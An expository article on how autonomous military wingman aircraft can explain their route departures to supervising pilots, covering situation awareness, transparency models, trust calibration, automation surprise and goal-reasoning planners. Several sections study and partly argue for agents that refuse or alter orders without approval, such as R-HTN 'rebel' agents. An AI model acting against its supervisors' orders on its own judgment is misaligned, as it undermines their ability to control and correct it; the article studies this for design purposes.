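# Explaining an autonomous wingman's decisions to the pilot who supervises it

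## The autonomous wingman and the person who supervises it

An autonomous wingman is an uncrewed military aircraft that flies with a crewed one and decides how to carry out broad orders. The name comes from formation flying, where a wingman is the pilot who flies beside a leader, watches the leader's blind spots and shares the work. An uncrewed wingman might scout ahead with a radar or a camera, jam enemy radars, carry extra weapons or relay radio messages. Several air forces are now flight-testing such aircraft. The supervisor is the person who gives the aircraft its orders and is responsible for what it does. That person may sit at a ground station or in the crewed aircraft, often as its pilot.

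The supervisor of an autonomous wingman gives it an order such as "search this valley for radars and stay out of missile range", and the aircraft works out its own route, height and use of sensors. A remotely controlled drone usually turns because its pilot steered it. An autopilot follows the height, heading or list of points that the crew entered, so any other path suggests a fault or a wrong setting. A wingman may also turn unexpectedly because it has found a better way to carry out its order, or has detected something that its software ranks as more urgent. Leaving an assigned route or task without a new order is a departure, and the supervisor usually has to judge quickly, from a small display, whether it is sound.

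### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control for directing a machine by setting goals and limits, watching it and stepping in when needed, instead of steering it. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a sequence of five human roles taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes to correct it, and learns from the outcome. Poor planning and instruction leave more to monitor and correct. For example, a supervisor who decided before take-off whether the wingman may abandon its search to help a damaged aircraft has less to work out when it does so.

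The same review reproduces a ten-step scale, by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, of how much a computer decides. At level 1 the human does everything. From level 2 to level 4 the computer offers options, narrowing them from a full set to a single suggestion. At level 5 it acts once the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts first and informs the human as necessary, at level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it "decides" to. Level 10 leaves the human out. The computer is equally free to act at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in how it reports to the human. For a wingman that already acts on its own, much of the designer's remaining task is therefore to decide what to tell the supervisor and when.

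Research on uncrewed aircraft often examines two arrangements from the middle of the scale: management by consent, in which the machine must ask before it acts, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the human overrules it. Neither performed best in every study. In a 2002 simulation by Ruff and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, people controlling one, two or four aircraft destroyed the most targets per missile fired under management by consent. A second study by the same group in 2004 found no significant performance advantage for consent, though participants hardly used the automated aid in either arrangement. Cummings and Mitchell (2006) gave operators four aircraft and found the worst performance under an arrangement close to consent, when events forced a lot of replanning. Airline pilots in a 1998 survey preferred consent in normal conditions and exception when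 they were short of time or heavily loaded, which fits the idea that requests for permission are most burdensome when attention is scarce.

A departure in combat will often resemble management by exception, because waiting for an answer could defeat its purpose. The supervisor then has to notice the departure, understand it and decide whether to object.

### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness, as human-factors researchers usually define it, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force.

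For example, a pilot may be supervising a wingman that is searching a valley. At level 1, the pilot sees that the aircraft has turned north-east and begun to climb. At level 2, the pilot understands that it turned because a second wingman has lost its radar. At level 3, the pilot predicts that the two aircraft will meet in four minutes and that the first will then lack the fuel to finish searching the valley. A pilot can reach level 1 without reaching levels 2 and 3.

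Pilots often fail at even the first level. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Muthard and Wickens in which pilots detected only about 30% of the changes that should have led them to revise their flight plan. In a study by Mumaw and colleagues, pilots caught one of 32 unexpected mode changes in their own cockpit automation. Neither study involved a wingman, and 32 cases is a small sample, but in both, trained pilots were monitoring equipment they were responsible for.

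The supervisor also needs to be aware of more than the task. Endsley's webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* separates awareness of the task, of the agent (software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence), and of the teamwork between human and agent. For the pilot above, this means knowing about the valley and its radars, the wingman's state and plans, and who is now covering what. A display can show the valley and its radars well but leave the pilot unaware of the wingman's state and plans.

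Better situation awareness probably improves performance, though much of the evidence is correlational. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US science academies, cites 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate association with task performance. Heavier workload can reduce awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task, and awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. A pilot supervising a wingman also has an aircraft to fly, so the heavier condition is the more relevant one.

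*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes two criticisms of situation awareness as a concept. Sarter and Woods objected that the term is only a label for a mixture of mental processes, and another criticism is that three levels oversimplify how people keep track of events. All 14 reviews still refer to Endsley's levels, as do most experiments on supervising autonomous machines.

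### Measuring it

Researchers measure what a supervisor knows in three main ways. The first is to stop the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions with right and wrong answers. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The second is to ask such questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible, and to time the answers. A slow correct answer suggests that the person had to look for the information. The third is to ask people to rate their own awareness, usually after the mission. The most common scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART).

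In an invented example of probe scoring, an experimenter freezes a simulated mission three times and asks the supervisor six questions at each stop, two for each level of awareness. Each question has three possible answers. A level 1 question might be which way the wingman is heading, a level 2 question why it left its route, and a level 3 question whether it will reach its fuel limit before it finishes the search. The supervisor answers 18 questions in total, six per level, and gets five right at level 1, three at level 2 and one at level 3.

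Her overall score is 9 out of 18, or 50%. Her scores by level are 83%, 50% and 17%, which is far more informative because it shows that she knows where the aircraft is but has little idea what it will do next. Someone guessing among three answers would get two out of six right on average, and three or more right about a third of the time, so her level 2 score alone, three out of six, is weak evidence that she understood anything. Experimenters need many participants and many questions before they can conclude much from a difference between two displays.

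Now suppose she rates her own awareness at 6 out of 7. The two numbers can disagree because a threat she never noticed does not lower her rating. She may also assume that she understood the mission because it went well. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports this bias for SART, along with links between self-ratings and both confidence and workload. Some of the studies it covers found a moderate correlation between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation.

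That counts against self-ratings, but all the review's evidence on their validity comes from a single 2020 analysis by Endsley, who also invented SAGAT. Probes have weaknesses too. They test only what the experimenter thought to ask, and a blanked screen penalises a supervisor who does not memorise the fuel state because she can normally read it whenever she wants. Asking questions during the task avoids the blank screen, but it adds work and may direct her attention to what is being tested. The review still recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, while noting concerns about its usability.

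Testers have fewer ways to measure situation awareness outside the simulator, because they cannot freeze an aircraft in flight. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that military testers have no single standard method for measuring it, even though the systems they test are commonly required to maintain or improve it. A claim that a display "improved situation awareness" may therefore be based on participants' correct answers in one study and on their feeling of being well informed in another.

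### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), another Army Research Laboratory report, proposed the SAT model, which much later work uses. The model sorts what an agent shows its supervisor into three levels, which correspond to the supervisor's need to perceive, understand and anticipate. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the consequences it predicts and the likelihood of success or failure.

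The table applies the model to the wingman that leaves its valley. The messages are invented, and the last column gives, for each level, one thing the aircraft's software might have to estimate.

| SAT level | Message to the supervisor | What may be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1: plans and actions | "Leaving search route. Turning north-east to join Wingman Two." | Wingman Two's position, if its last report is 40 seconds old |
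| 2: reasoning | "Wingman Two has lost its radar. This is the nearest aircraft with enough fuel to cover it." | Whether the radar has failed or Wingman Two has gone silent on purpose |
| 3: projected outcomes | "Joining in 4 minutes. Valley search will finish 10 to 15 minutes late, or not at all if the escort runs long." | How long Wingman Two will need cover |

The second message is useful partly because it lets the supervisor correct the wingman's reasoning. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent whose plan respects three constraints. The human has information the agent lacks and knows that one of the constraints is unimportant. If the agent lists its constraints, the human can tell it to drop that one. For example, a wingman might take a long route to avoid a missile battery that,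 according to that morning's intelligence, has moved. A supervisor who saw only the route would see that the aircraft was slow but not why.

In Endsley's scheme, each level of situation awareness depends on the one before it, so a person who has not perceived the turn cannot understand it. The levels of the SAT model, however, are separate kinds of information, and a designer can supply one without another. In 2014, Chen and colleagues gave the example of an operator short of time, who may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasons. Experiments are needed to determine whether reasons are the right thing to cut under time pressure, because the model alone cannot settle this.

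Both the 2014 and the 2018 versions of the scheme place uncertainty at level 3, because forecasts depend on things nobody knows exactly. The National Academies committee, drawing on work by Endsley and Jones, finds uncertainty at every level. It can affect the data, their interpretation, the projection and the decision, since the best available action may still fail. The committee's account fits the wingman better, as the table's last column suggests, and it also fits what designers have built. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe in the 2018 paper, the display for a supply-carrying robot added uncertainty to the three levels as a fourth layer. The uncertainty was about level 1 information, and the display drew it as halos around icons for things the robot had perceived in its surroundings. So when a study reports that showing uncertainty helped, or made no difference, it is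 worth checking what the uncertainty was about.

How the wingman presents uncertainty also matters. Chen and colleagues warned in 2014 that people read numerical probabilities badly, especially near the extremes. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it looks fivefold when written as odds (from 19:1 to 99:1). They suggested using ranges or graphics instead of single numbers. They also suggested wording military forecasts as the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take greater risks to avoid a loss. However, they called the literature on the subject "anything but clear", and in one air traffic study they cite, adding projected paths to a display of uncertainty did not significantly improve accuracy.

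### Transparency, explanation and trust

Studies often measure transparency, explanation and trust together, and the three are easily confused. Transparency is how far a system lets its supervisor see its plans, reasons and forecasts. Chen and colleagues defined it in 2014 as a quality of the interface, while a report by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, defines it as the operator's awareness of what the agent is doing and intends to do. A screen full of accurate reasons that the pilot never has time to read is transparent under the first definition but not the second. An experimenter who treats transparency as a property of the system and awareness as a property of the supervisor can vary transparency and measure awareness.

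An explanation gives the reasons for a particular action or decision. According to the National Academies committee, display transparency supports awareness as events unfold, while explanations generally cover past events and improve the supervisor's mental model, or understanding of how the system behaves in general. In the committee's opinion, decisions in fast military operations will depend mainly on the live display, and explanations will help later by improving awareness on the next mission. The committee also reports a contrary view, which it attributes to Miller, that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to review an AI system's performance as it happens, so they will have to gain that understanding from training and briefing beforehand or debriefing afterwards.

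A wingman's departure makes the distinction less clear. The message "Wingman Two has lost its radar" is an explanation that belongs to SAT level 2 and is useful mainly in the next half minute.

Trust is an attitude of the supervisor, the expectation that the aircraft will help in a situation where it might not. More of it is not automatically better. The aim is calibrated trust: relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues, in the 2010 review, put the standard as a comparison of probabilities. The human should intervene only if

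P(own decision is correct) > P(machine's decision is correct).

Overreliance, which many studies call complacency, means accepting the machine's action or advice without checking it as much as needed. The opposite error, disuse, means overruling or ignoring the machine when it is right.

Suppose a wingman departs from its route 20 times, 16 times for good reasons and four times because of a fault. One supervisor accepts every departure and is right 16 times. Another overrules three of the four faulty departures and, by mistake, one of the sound ones, and is right 18 times. Both might give the same answer on a trust questionnaire, but only the second has calibrated trust, or something close to it. Telling them apart requires a record of what each did when the aircraft was wrong.

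People tend to overrate their own accuracy, but they also tend to rely too heavily on machines, and the circumstances help determine which error they make. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues that the 2010 review describes, participants who made their own decision before seeing an automated target detector's answer tended to stick with it, even when the detector's answer was better. Participants who saw the detector's answer together with the scene tended to over-rely on it. Other work in the review found overreliance when people had several tasks at once but not when they had only one, so a pilot who must supervise a wingman while flying may be at risk of it. High reliability makes the problem worse in one respect, because people who have learned that a system is nearly always right stop looking for its errors.

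Some people overrule a machine because they misjudge how good it is, and a clearer display might help them. Others know that the machine is better and overrule it anyway to keep control of the decision, so better information would not solve the problem. In a study by Beck and colleagues, 84% of participants who knew that a target detector was superior still tended not to use it. Training with feedback and practice scenarios reduced both kinds of error.

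A rise in trust is a poor measure of whether transparency works. Chen and colleagues stated in 2014 that they did not expect trust to increase with transparency, because a display that reveals an agent to be unreliable should lower trust. The National Academies committee adds that explanations can raise trust at the risk of overreliance, even when they contain no meaningful new information. A study in which the agent is always right cannot detect overreliance, because any increase in trust looks like an improvement.

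Researchers have approached the supervisor's problem through theory, software that produces explanations, simulator and display experiments, design studies with pilots and drone operators, and flight tests. In the experiments, researchers can plant faults and so know which of the wingman's decisions the supervisor should have overruled, but the stakes are artificial. Interviews record what experienced crews say they want. Flight tests involve real aircraft and real workload, but researchers get few flights and cannot pause them.

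## Why a wingman that leaves its route to help a teammate is hard to read

When a wingman turns off its route to help a teammate, the supervisor sees the turn but not the calculation behind it. The Tactical Battle Manager, a program the US Naval Research Laboratory wrote to fly uncrewed wingmen in simulated air combat, shows what such a calculation can involve. The design dates from 2017 and newer aircraft may work differently, but its developers published enough detail to trace what leads a wingman to turn off its route.

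*NRL's UAV 'Wingman' Technology Used in Air Combat Trials* (Parry, 2017), a news release from the laboratory, describes simulated fights in which an operator controls the lead aircraft and a copy of the program flies each wingman. The fights take place beyond visual range, with missiles that reach about 50 kilometres and opponents that may start hundreds of kilometres apart. No aircraft's sensors cover the whole fight, so the team pools what it detects. A wingman may therefore react to something that only a third aircraft's radar has picked up.

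### How the program comes to leave a route

Ordinary planning software looks for a way to reach a goal that someone has set. An agent with goal reasoning can also drop, change or adopt goals when events differ from what it expected. The Tactical Battle Manager does this in a repeating cycle:

1. It predicts. A fast, simplified simulation runs the fight forward on the assumption that every aircraft continues with its present plan, and the program stores the expected picture for each second.
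2. It looks for a discrepancy, which is a difference between what it expected and what it observes. Seven detectors cover an unexpected missile, a hostile aircraft that has changed its plan or target, one that is closing to attack range, an exposed opponent, low fuel, empty weapons, and a general picture that has drifted too far from the forecast.
3. It changes its goal if one of its rules calls for a change.
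4. It simulates candidate plans, which it builds by filling in templates from air combat specialists with particular headings and targets.
5. It picks the plan whose simulated result comes closest to the goal.

A goal in this program is a list of preferred values between 0 and 1, one for each of several "desires". The desires include the aircraft's own safety, a teammate's safety, avoiding contact with more opponents and attacking aggressively. When the goal changes, so do the preferred values, so an aircraft that gave little weight to a teammate's safety a moment ago may now give it a lot.

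None of the seven detectors checks specifically for a teammate in trouble. A wingman that leaves its route to help one would probably be responding to a related event, such as a hostile aircraft switching its target to the teammate, or the general detector registering that the teammate is less safe than forecast. The pilot may be watching the teammate while the program is responding to a small change in an opponent's heading.

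The rules can also produce different behaviour in similar situations. Under one rule, the program changes its goal if a hostile aircraft turns to attack the wingman from within a set distance, but ignores the same turn from just beyond it. The two cases could look almost identical on the pilot's map.

The program also switches goals immediately when a human teammate or the lead aircraft sends a new command. A supervisor who did not hear the command sees the same sort of turn as when the program changes goals on its own.

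For each discrepancy that triggers a response, the program records the kind, the priority, the object involved, the value expected and the value observed. This is most of the information needed for an explanation, but it still has to be put into words a pilot can use. The program also stores its forecast, but each new simulation erases the previous one.

A pilot could know every rule the program follows and still not predict the wingman's turn. Parry quotes David Aha, who led the laboratory's adaptive systems section, as saying that such agents can select goals "that are not pre-programmed". C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet that interviewed Aha and the engineer Justin Karneeb, describes an aircraft choosing from a predefined set of manoeuvres. Both descriptions seem right. Specialists wrote the rules and the plan templates, and the mission briefing ranks the goals, but how the program combines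 them depends on events and on simulations that take a fraction of a second.

In 200 simulated battles of four aircraft against four, the program beat a scripted opponent 165 times, lost five times and drew the rest. It also beat a version of itself that had every detector switched off except the one for missiles, 124 to 53. So noticing discrepancies, which makes the aircraft depart from its plan, also seems to help it win.

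The measures in these battles were kills and wins. The developers relied on expert rules partly so that a human teammate would find the aircraft reasonable and predictable, but no human teammate took part in the battles. Parry relays, without giving numbers, that expert pilots in early trials had a positive attitude towards trusting the program. The pilots could have had that attitude with little idea why the aircraft acted as it did.

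### One change of goal, worked through

Suppose the wingman is searching a valley and has three desires: its own safety, its teammate's safety and coverage of the area. The first two come from the Tactical Battle Manager, and the third was added to suit a search mission. All the numbers are invented.

The initial goal is (0.8, 0.3, 0.9), so the wingman should stay fairly safe and cover nearly all of the valley. The program simulates two plans and predicts (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) for staying on route and (0.5, 0.8, 0.3) for leaving to help the teammate. A discrepancy then triggers a rule that changes the goal to (0.6, 0.9, 0.3).

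The developers specify that the planner compares plans with the goal by similarity. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, serves here only as an illustration of such a measure. For the plan of staying on route, the distance from the old goal is

√[(0.8 − 0.9)² + (0.3 − 0.2)² + (0.9 − 0.9)²] = √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

The other three distances follow in the same way.

| Goal in force | Distance to "stay on route" | Distance to "cover the teammate" | Plan chosen |
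|---|---|---|---|
| Before: (0.8, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0.84 | Stay |
| After: (0.6, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.97 | 0.14 | Cover |

The wingman switches plans only because its goal has changed; the predicted results of both plans are the same as before. The goal is the only part of the calculation that an ordinary map display can't show, so the pilot just sees the aircraft turn away from the valley it was searching.

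Matching a goal can also lead to choices that look odd even to someone who knows the goal. A third plan might have the wingman cover the teammate from a distance and keep searching part of the valley, with a predicted result of (0.6, 0.8, 0.6). This plan is at least as good as the close escort on every desire. But it provides more coverage than the goal specifies, which puts it farther from the new goal than the close escort, at a distance of 0.32, so the program would choose the close escort. A pilot who asked why the wingman had stopped searching altogether would then get a true answer that sounded like a mistake. This happens with Euclidean distance but might not happen with the measure the developers used.

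### What the pilot can infer from the turn

The pilot sees the wingman leave its route and has to infer why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when this type of wingman has left its route in the past, it was avoiding a threat in 40% of cases, someone else had retasked it in 30%, it was supporting a teammate in 20%, and it had a fault in 10%.

The chance of a turn towards the teammate depends on the cause. A wingman that is going to help will nearly always turn that way, so the chance is 0.9. One that is dodging a missile battery might happen to turn that way, with a chance of 0.2. The chance is 0.3 for retasking and 0.25 for a fault. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these chances by the prior probability of its cause, then divides each product by the total, 0.375.

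| Cause | Share of all departures | Chance of a turn towards the teammate | Product | Probability after seeing the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a threat | 40% | 0.20 | 0.080 | 21% |
| Retasking by someone else | 30% | 0.30 | 0.090 | 24% |
| Supporting the teammate | 20% | 0.90 | 0.180 | 48% |
| Fault | 10% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 7% |

The pilot cannot tell from the track alone why the wingman turned. The turn raises the probability that it is helping a teammate from 20% to 48%, but that is still slightly less likely than not, and there is about a 1 in 15 chance that the aircraft has a fault.

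If the pilot knows that nobody has retasked the wingman, support for the explanation that it is helping a teammate rises to 63%. If she can also rule out a threat, support rises to 88%. She could instead keep watching, because a wingman that is avoiding a missile battery will eventually turn somewhere else, but waiting uses up the time in which she could usefully object.

Even if the pilot knew the cause of the departure, she still could not tell whether to accept it. The Tactical Battle Manager uses each opponent's angle, speed and height to label it as attacking or evading, and it could mislabel an opponent on an unusual path. If a quarter of all support departures began with a mistaken assessment that the teammate was in danger, only 36% of these turns would be sound support. The pilot needs to know how the aircraft assessed the teammate's situation and what it based that assessment on.

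### Automation surprise

Airline pilots had a simpler version of this problem when computers took over much of the flying. The researcher Earl Wiener summed up the most common questions in those cockpits as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" These questions closely match the three levels of situation awareness and of the SAT model.

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) surveyed 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline about times when the flight management system, which steers the aircraft along a stored path, had surprised them. They got 135 replies. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the crew had not commanded. Most often, the system had been holding a chosen rate of climb or descent and switched modes because the airspeed had left its permitted range. The switch protected the aircraft but could change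 its vertical speed dramatically. Flight tests of newer systems also show behaviour that is correct but unexpected.

One crew reported that their aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started descending. Air traffic control had earlier told the pilots to level off 2,000 feet below their planned cruising height, and they had not entered the new height in the computer. While they worked this out, the speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its stored path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Each step followed from the data stored in the computer, and no equipment had failed.

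Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply, so the counts are a poor measure of how often surprises happen. But Sarter and Woods saw the same difficulties when they watched ten crews learning to fly the same type of aircraft. Many of the pilots could describe what the system did in a normal take-off but had trouble applying that knowledge to an aborted one.

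*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) names three conditions that together make surprise most likely: the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A wingman that leaves its route to help a teammate meets the first condition by definition. Gaps in understanding are hard to avoid when the wingman's choice of plan depends on simulations of other aircraft, whereas an autopilot has a fixed list of modes that a pilot could learn from the manual. Of the three conditions, designers can do the most about weak feedback.

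Woods and Sarter also found that crews generally discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays that reported the automation's state. The crew would look for the reason only after the aircraft had flown through the height at which it should have levelled off, and by then there may be too little time to recover. A pilot supervising a wingman is in a worse position, because she cannot feel the other aircraft slow down or pitch up and may be looking elsewhere when it turns.

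Woods and Sarter acknowledge that most of these breakdowns in airliners had no serious consequences, because experienced crews caught them or circumstances were forgiving. Combat is likely to be less forgiving. They describe an "escalation principle", by which trouble and a faster pace increase the need for monitoring and communication just when people have the least attention to spare. A teammate in trouble can prompt a wingman to leave its route while also giving the supervisor more to do. Olson, in a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, likewise argued that the problems found in transport aircraft apply across many highly automated domains.

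### Why a human wingman's help is easier to read

People in teams often leave their own work to help each other, which researchers call backup behaviour. UC San Diego's *Team Monitoring/Backup Behavior* reproduces a definition from Marks and colleagues that divides it into giving a teammate spoken feedback or coaching, helping the teammate carry out an action, and taking over a task completely. A wingman can give some help without leaving its route, for example by reporting a teammate's failed radar.

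To back each other up, teammates need to know who needs help. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2014), link backup to two other habits of good teams, watching each other's performance and talking about what they see. They had 24 pairs of people each supervise 24 simulated search-and-rescue robots. Some pairs shared all the robots, while in others each person controlled 12. Sharing made it easier for partners to back each other up, and a computer model of the pairs' work became significantly more accurate once it included backup.

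In their model, conversation lengthens the time an operator spends on each robot, but if the operators are talking when one of them notices an error, the probability of correcting it rises from p to p + p′. Operators therefore need to talk enough to correct mistakes without keeping robots waiting too long. A wingman's messages probably involve the same trade-off, since the pilot has to take time from flying to read them.

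Among other advantages, human wingmen and their leaders have learned the same procedures, so each has a fair idea of what the other would consider an emergency. Airlines train for this through crew resource management, which Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace to a series of accidents about 40 years earlier that investigators blamed on the crews. The training teaches pilots to draw on their teammates' opinions and abilities. Shively and colleagues think automation research now faces a similar problem.

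The pilots have also attended the same briefing, which may have settled who covers whom and when anyone may leave a task. The Tactical Battle Manager receives a digital version. Aha gave C4ISRNET the example of a briefing that lets an aircraft fire only at targets its commander has marked in advance. Such a briefing limits the aircraft, but the supervisor does not learn from it how the program will weigh its desires within those limits.

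A human wingman can also explain what is happening over the radio. Woods and Sarter point out that in a well-coordinated crew, the person flying would mention that the aircraft was becoming unusually hard to control, and a colleague could notice the extra effort and ask about it. Automation often compensates silently until it reaches its limits. None of these studies compared a human wingman with an uncrewed one, so the human's advantage is an inference from how teams and cockpits work, though it seems a safe one.

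The earlier example shows how much a single message might contribute. Suppose the wingman transmits "moving to cover Two" in 95% of support departures and in only 2% of those caused by a threat or retasking. Suppose a faulty wingman also sends it half the time, because the fault is in the software that writes the messages. Given both the turn and the message, the probability of support is 91%, but the probability of a fault is still about 7%, the same as before the message. The message mostly rules out a threat or retasking. To detect a fault, the pilot needs something she can check, such as the teammate's own report that its radar has failed.

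### What helping costs

When the wingman leaves its route, its own job also goes undone. In the worked example, coverage of the valley drops from 0.9 to 0.3, and the supervisor may not notice the drop while she is trying to understand the turn.

Researchers have found a similar drawback in human teams. Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues note in *Harmful Help* (2008) that earlier research had shown that backup improved team performance when one member had far too much to do. They studied teams whose work was distributed differently and found that helpers neglected their own tasks, especially when workloads were about equal. People who had received a lot of help also did less of their own work in the next task, especially if a teammate could see their workload.

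Barnes and colleagues attribute the neglect to the limits of human attention. A computer's attention is not limited in the same way, but a wingman still has limited fuel and sensor time and can be in only one place at once. The comparison with human teams therefore applies to how work is divided. Sending an idle wingman to help disrupts little other work, while sending one from an equally urgent task may only leave that task undone. To judge whether a wingman was right to leave its route, a supervisor has to know what it was doing before and whether anyone will take over that task.

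Another study of teams, described by Social Science Space (2011), found that backup helped most early in a team's work, while members were still learning their tasks, and when someone had more to do than they could handle. Monitoring a teammate's performance had fewer drawbacks and more consistently positive effects. This suggests that a wingman could first watch the teammate and report the trouble, continuing its search until the supervisor answers or the situation becomes critical.

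### The case for allowing departures

Despite these difficulties, the main reason to let a wingman leave its route without an order is that the supervisor may be unable to give one. Aha told C4ISRNET that an agent must be able to react when the radio link fails, the operator is unavailable, or the enemy turns out much stronger or weaker than expected. Orders in the air are also often vague. Karneeb's example was "Take targets three and four", which leaves the aircraft to work out most of the details.

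A supervisor with a working radio may still fail to intervene in time. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) report that people controlling several drones in experiments by Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) frequently failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become dangerous. The users also had other tasks, such as positioning the drones to take photographs. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use these findings to justify their own planning program, and add that an enemy could cause such lapses on purpose by distracting the user.

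*Situation awareness recovery*, by Gartenberg and colleagues, is mainly about how people resume a task after an interruption. In one of its experiments, participants guided vehicles to targets, and some had to break off for a visual search on another panel. After the interruption they took longer to resume, scanned more objects and looked again at things they had already seen. This supports letting a wingman act by itself, since the supervisor may still be working out what is happening again when a decision is due. It also means that she may return to find the wingman somewhere she did not send it.

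R-HTN is a planner for agents that sometimes refuse or alter an order. It uses hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a task into smaller ones until each is a single action. Its designer supplies directives, which are tests that return true when something forbidden has happened, such as an aircraft entering a red zone. Before every move, the planner runs these tests on the current situation and then on the one the move would produce. If the move would break a directive, an "adaptive" agent takes the permitted move that leaves it closest to its destination, then plans again. A "nonadaptive" agent stops and waits for a new command, and a "compliant" agent ignores the directives.

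Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared the three on a 20-by-20 grid with five agents and ten red zones, which moved at random in most runs. Each step in open space added one penalty point, and each step into, out of or between red cells added 20. The results are averages over 100 runs at each setting.

| Agent | Destinations reached, out of five | Directive violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |
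| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |

The compliant agents also collected nearly twice as many penalty points as the adaptive ones. The nonadaptive agents stayed out of danger by holding back until someone gave them a new order, but this made them miss about half of their destinations.

The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage. Its user was software that assigned destinations at random, so nobody rerouted the compliant agents or gave the waiting ones a new order, as even an overloaded human sometimes would. The zero violations follow almost directly from the design, because the agents check every step and red zones never appear on top of them. Because no human took part, the experiment also cannot show whether a supervisor would have understood the detours.

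These agents also leave their routes only to avoid danger, which should be easier to understand than leaving to help a teammate. The red zone is on the user's map and the destination stays the same, so a detour around the zone needs little explanation. When the Tactical Battle Manager adopts a new goal, the destination may change too, and the reason may involve a third aircraft. Even R-HTN could puzzle its user if two directives conflicted, because the current version picks one arbitrarily.

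Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite three requirements from work by Mirsky, Shapiro and Rahwan, but leave them to future work: an agent that disobeys should explain why, have a defensible reason, and let the user overrule it. The Naval Research Laboratory's developers aimed for a compromise in which, according to Karneeb, the aircraft recommends a new sub-goal to the pilot and pursues it alone only if the pilot cannot be reached. This removes much of the surprise when the link is good, but it doesn't help a pilot who regains contact ten minutes after the aircraft has acted alone.

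The pilot also has too little control if she can only accept the wingman's departure or cancel it. Woods and Sarter argue that seeing a machine's reasoning helps little unless people can also direct the machine, because otherwise they can only take over the whole problem, often as it is getting worse. A pilot who understands that the wingman has left to cover a teammate may agree with the aim but dislike the plan. She would want to tell it to stay with the teammate for five minutes and then finish the valley.

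## What a useful explanation contains and how software can produce it

A pilot who wants to redirect a wingman first has to find out what it is trying to do. *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "rebel" for an agent that refuses or changes an order. The paper follows an imaginary delivery drone through several flights to work out what an operator might ask. The drone has to deliver a package to a drop-off point and return, and its operator is elsewhere and cannot see the area. If the drone flies straight there and back, the operator needs no explanation.

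In one case, a drone takes a longer route around a body of water because its software rates flying over water as dangerous, which the operator doesn't know. The operator first asks whether the drone was pursuing another goal, and the answer is no. The operator then asks whether it took the most efficient route, and the answer is yes, given its preferences. Finally, the operator asks why it didn't just cross the water, and the answer is that crossing was too dangerous. The second answer is true only by the drone's own measure of efficiency, so an operator who was thinking of distance would need the third answer to make sense of it.

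In another case the operator knows about the water but not about a large fire on the route. The drone turns back at the fire, goes around the water the other way and delivers the package. By then it is short of fuel, so it flies home over the water after all. Someone watching the track might think it had collected a second package near the fire and dropped it off beside the water. The operator asks why it turned, why it came home over the water, and why it had not crossed the water as soon as it met the fire. The last question is the hardest for software to answer because it depends on the drone's fuel estimate at the fire, which still showed enough fuel to go around. A program that kept only its latest estimate could not give that answer.

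In the case closest to a wingman helping a teammate, the drone comes across a car crash, abandons its delivery and airlifts the driver to hospital, though Dannenhauer and colleagues admit that such an airlift may be beyond current drones. Carrying the driver uses so much fuel that the drone has to go home with the package undelivered. The operator again asks whether the drone was pursuing another goal, and this time the answer is yes. The operator also asks why it put the driver first and why it did not finish the delivery afterwards.

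### Goals and routes need separate answers

The drone has to be able to answer "were you pursuing another goal?" separately from "why this path?", because a good reason for a path can hide a change of goal. After the crash, the drone could truthfully report that it took the shortest route to the hospital, but that would not help an operator who didn't know why it was going to a hospital. In the water case, the answer about the goal reassures the operator that the package is still on its way but doesn't explain the detour.

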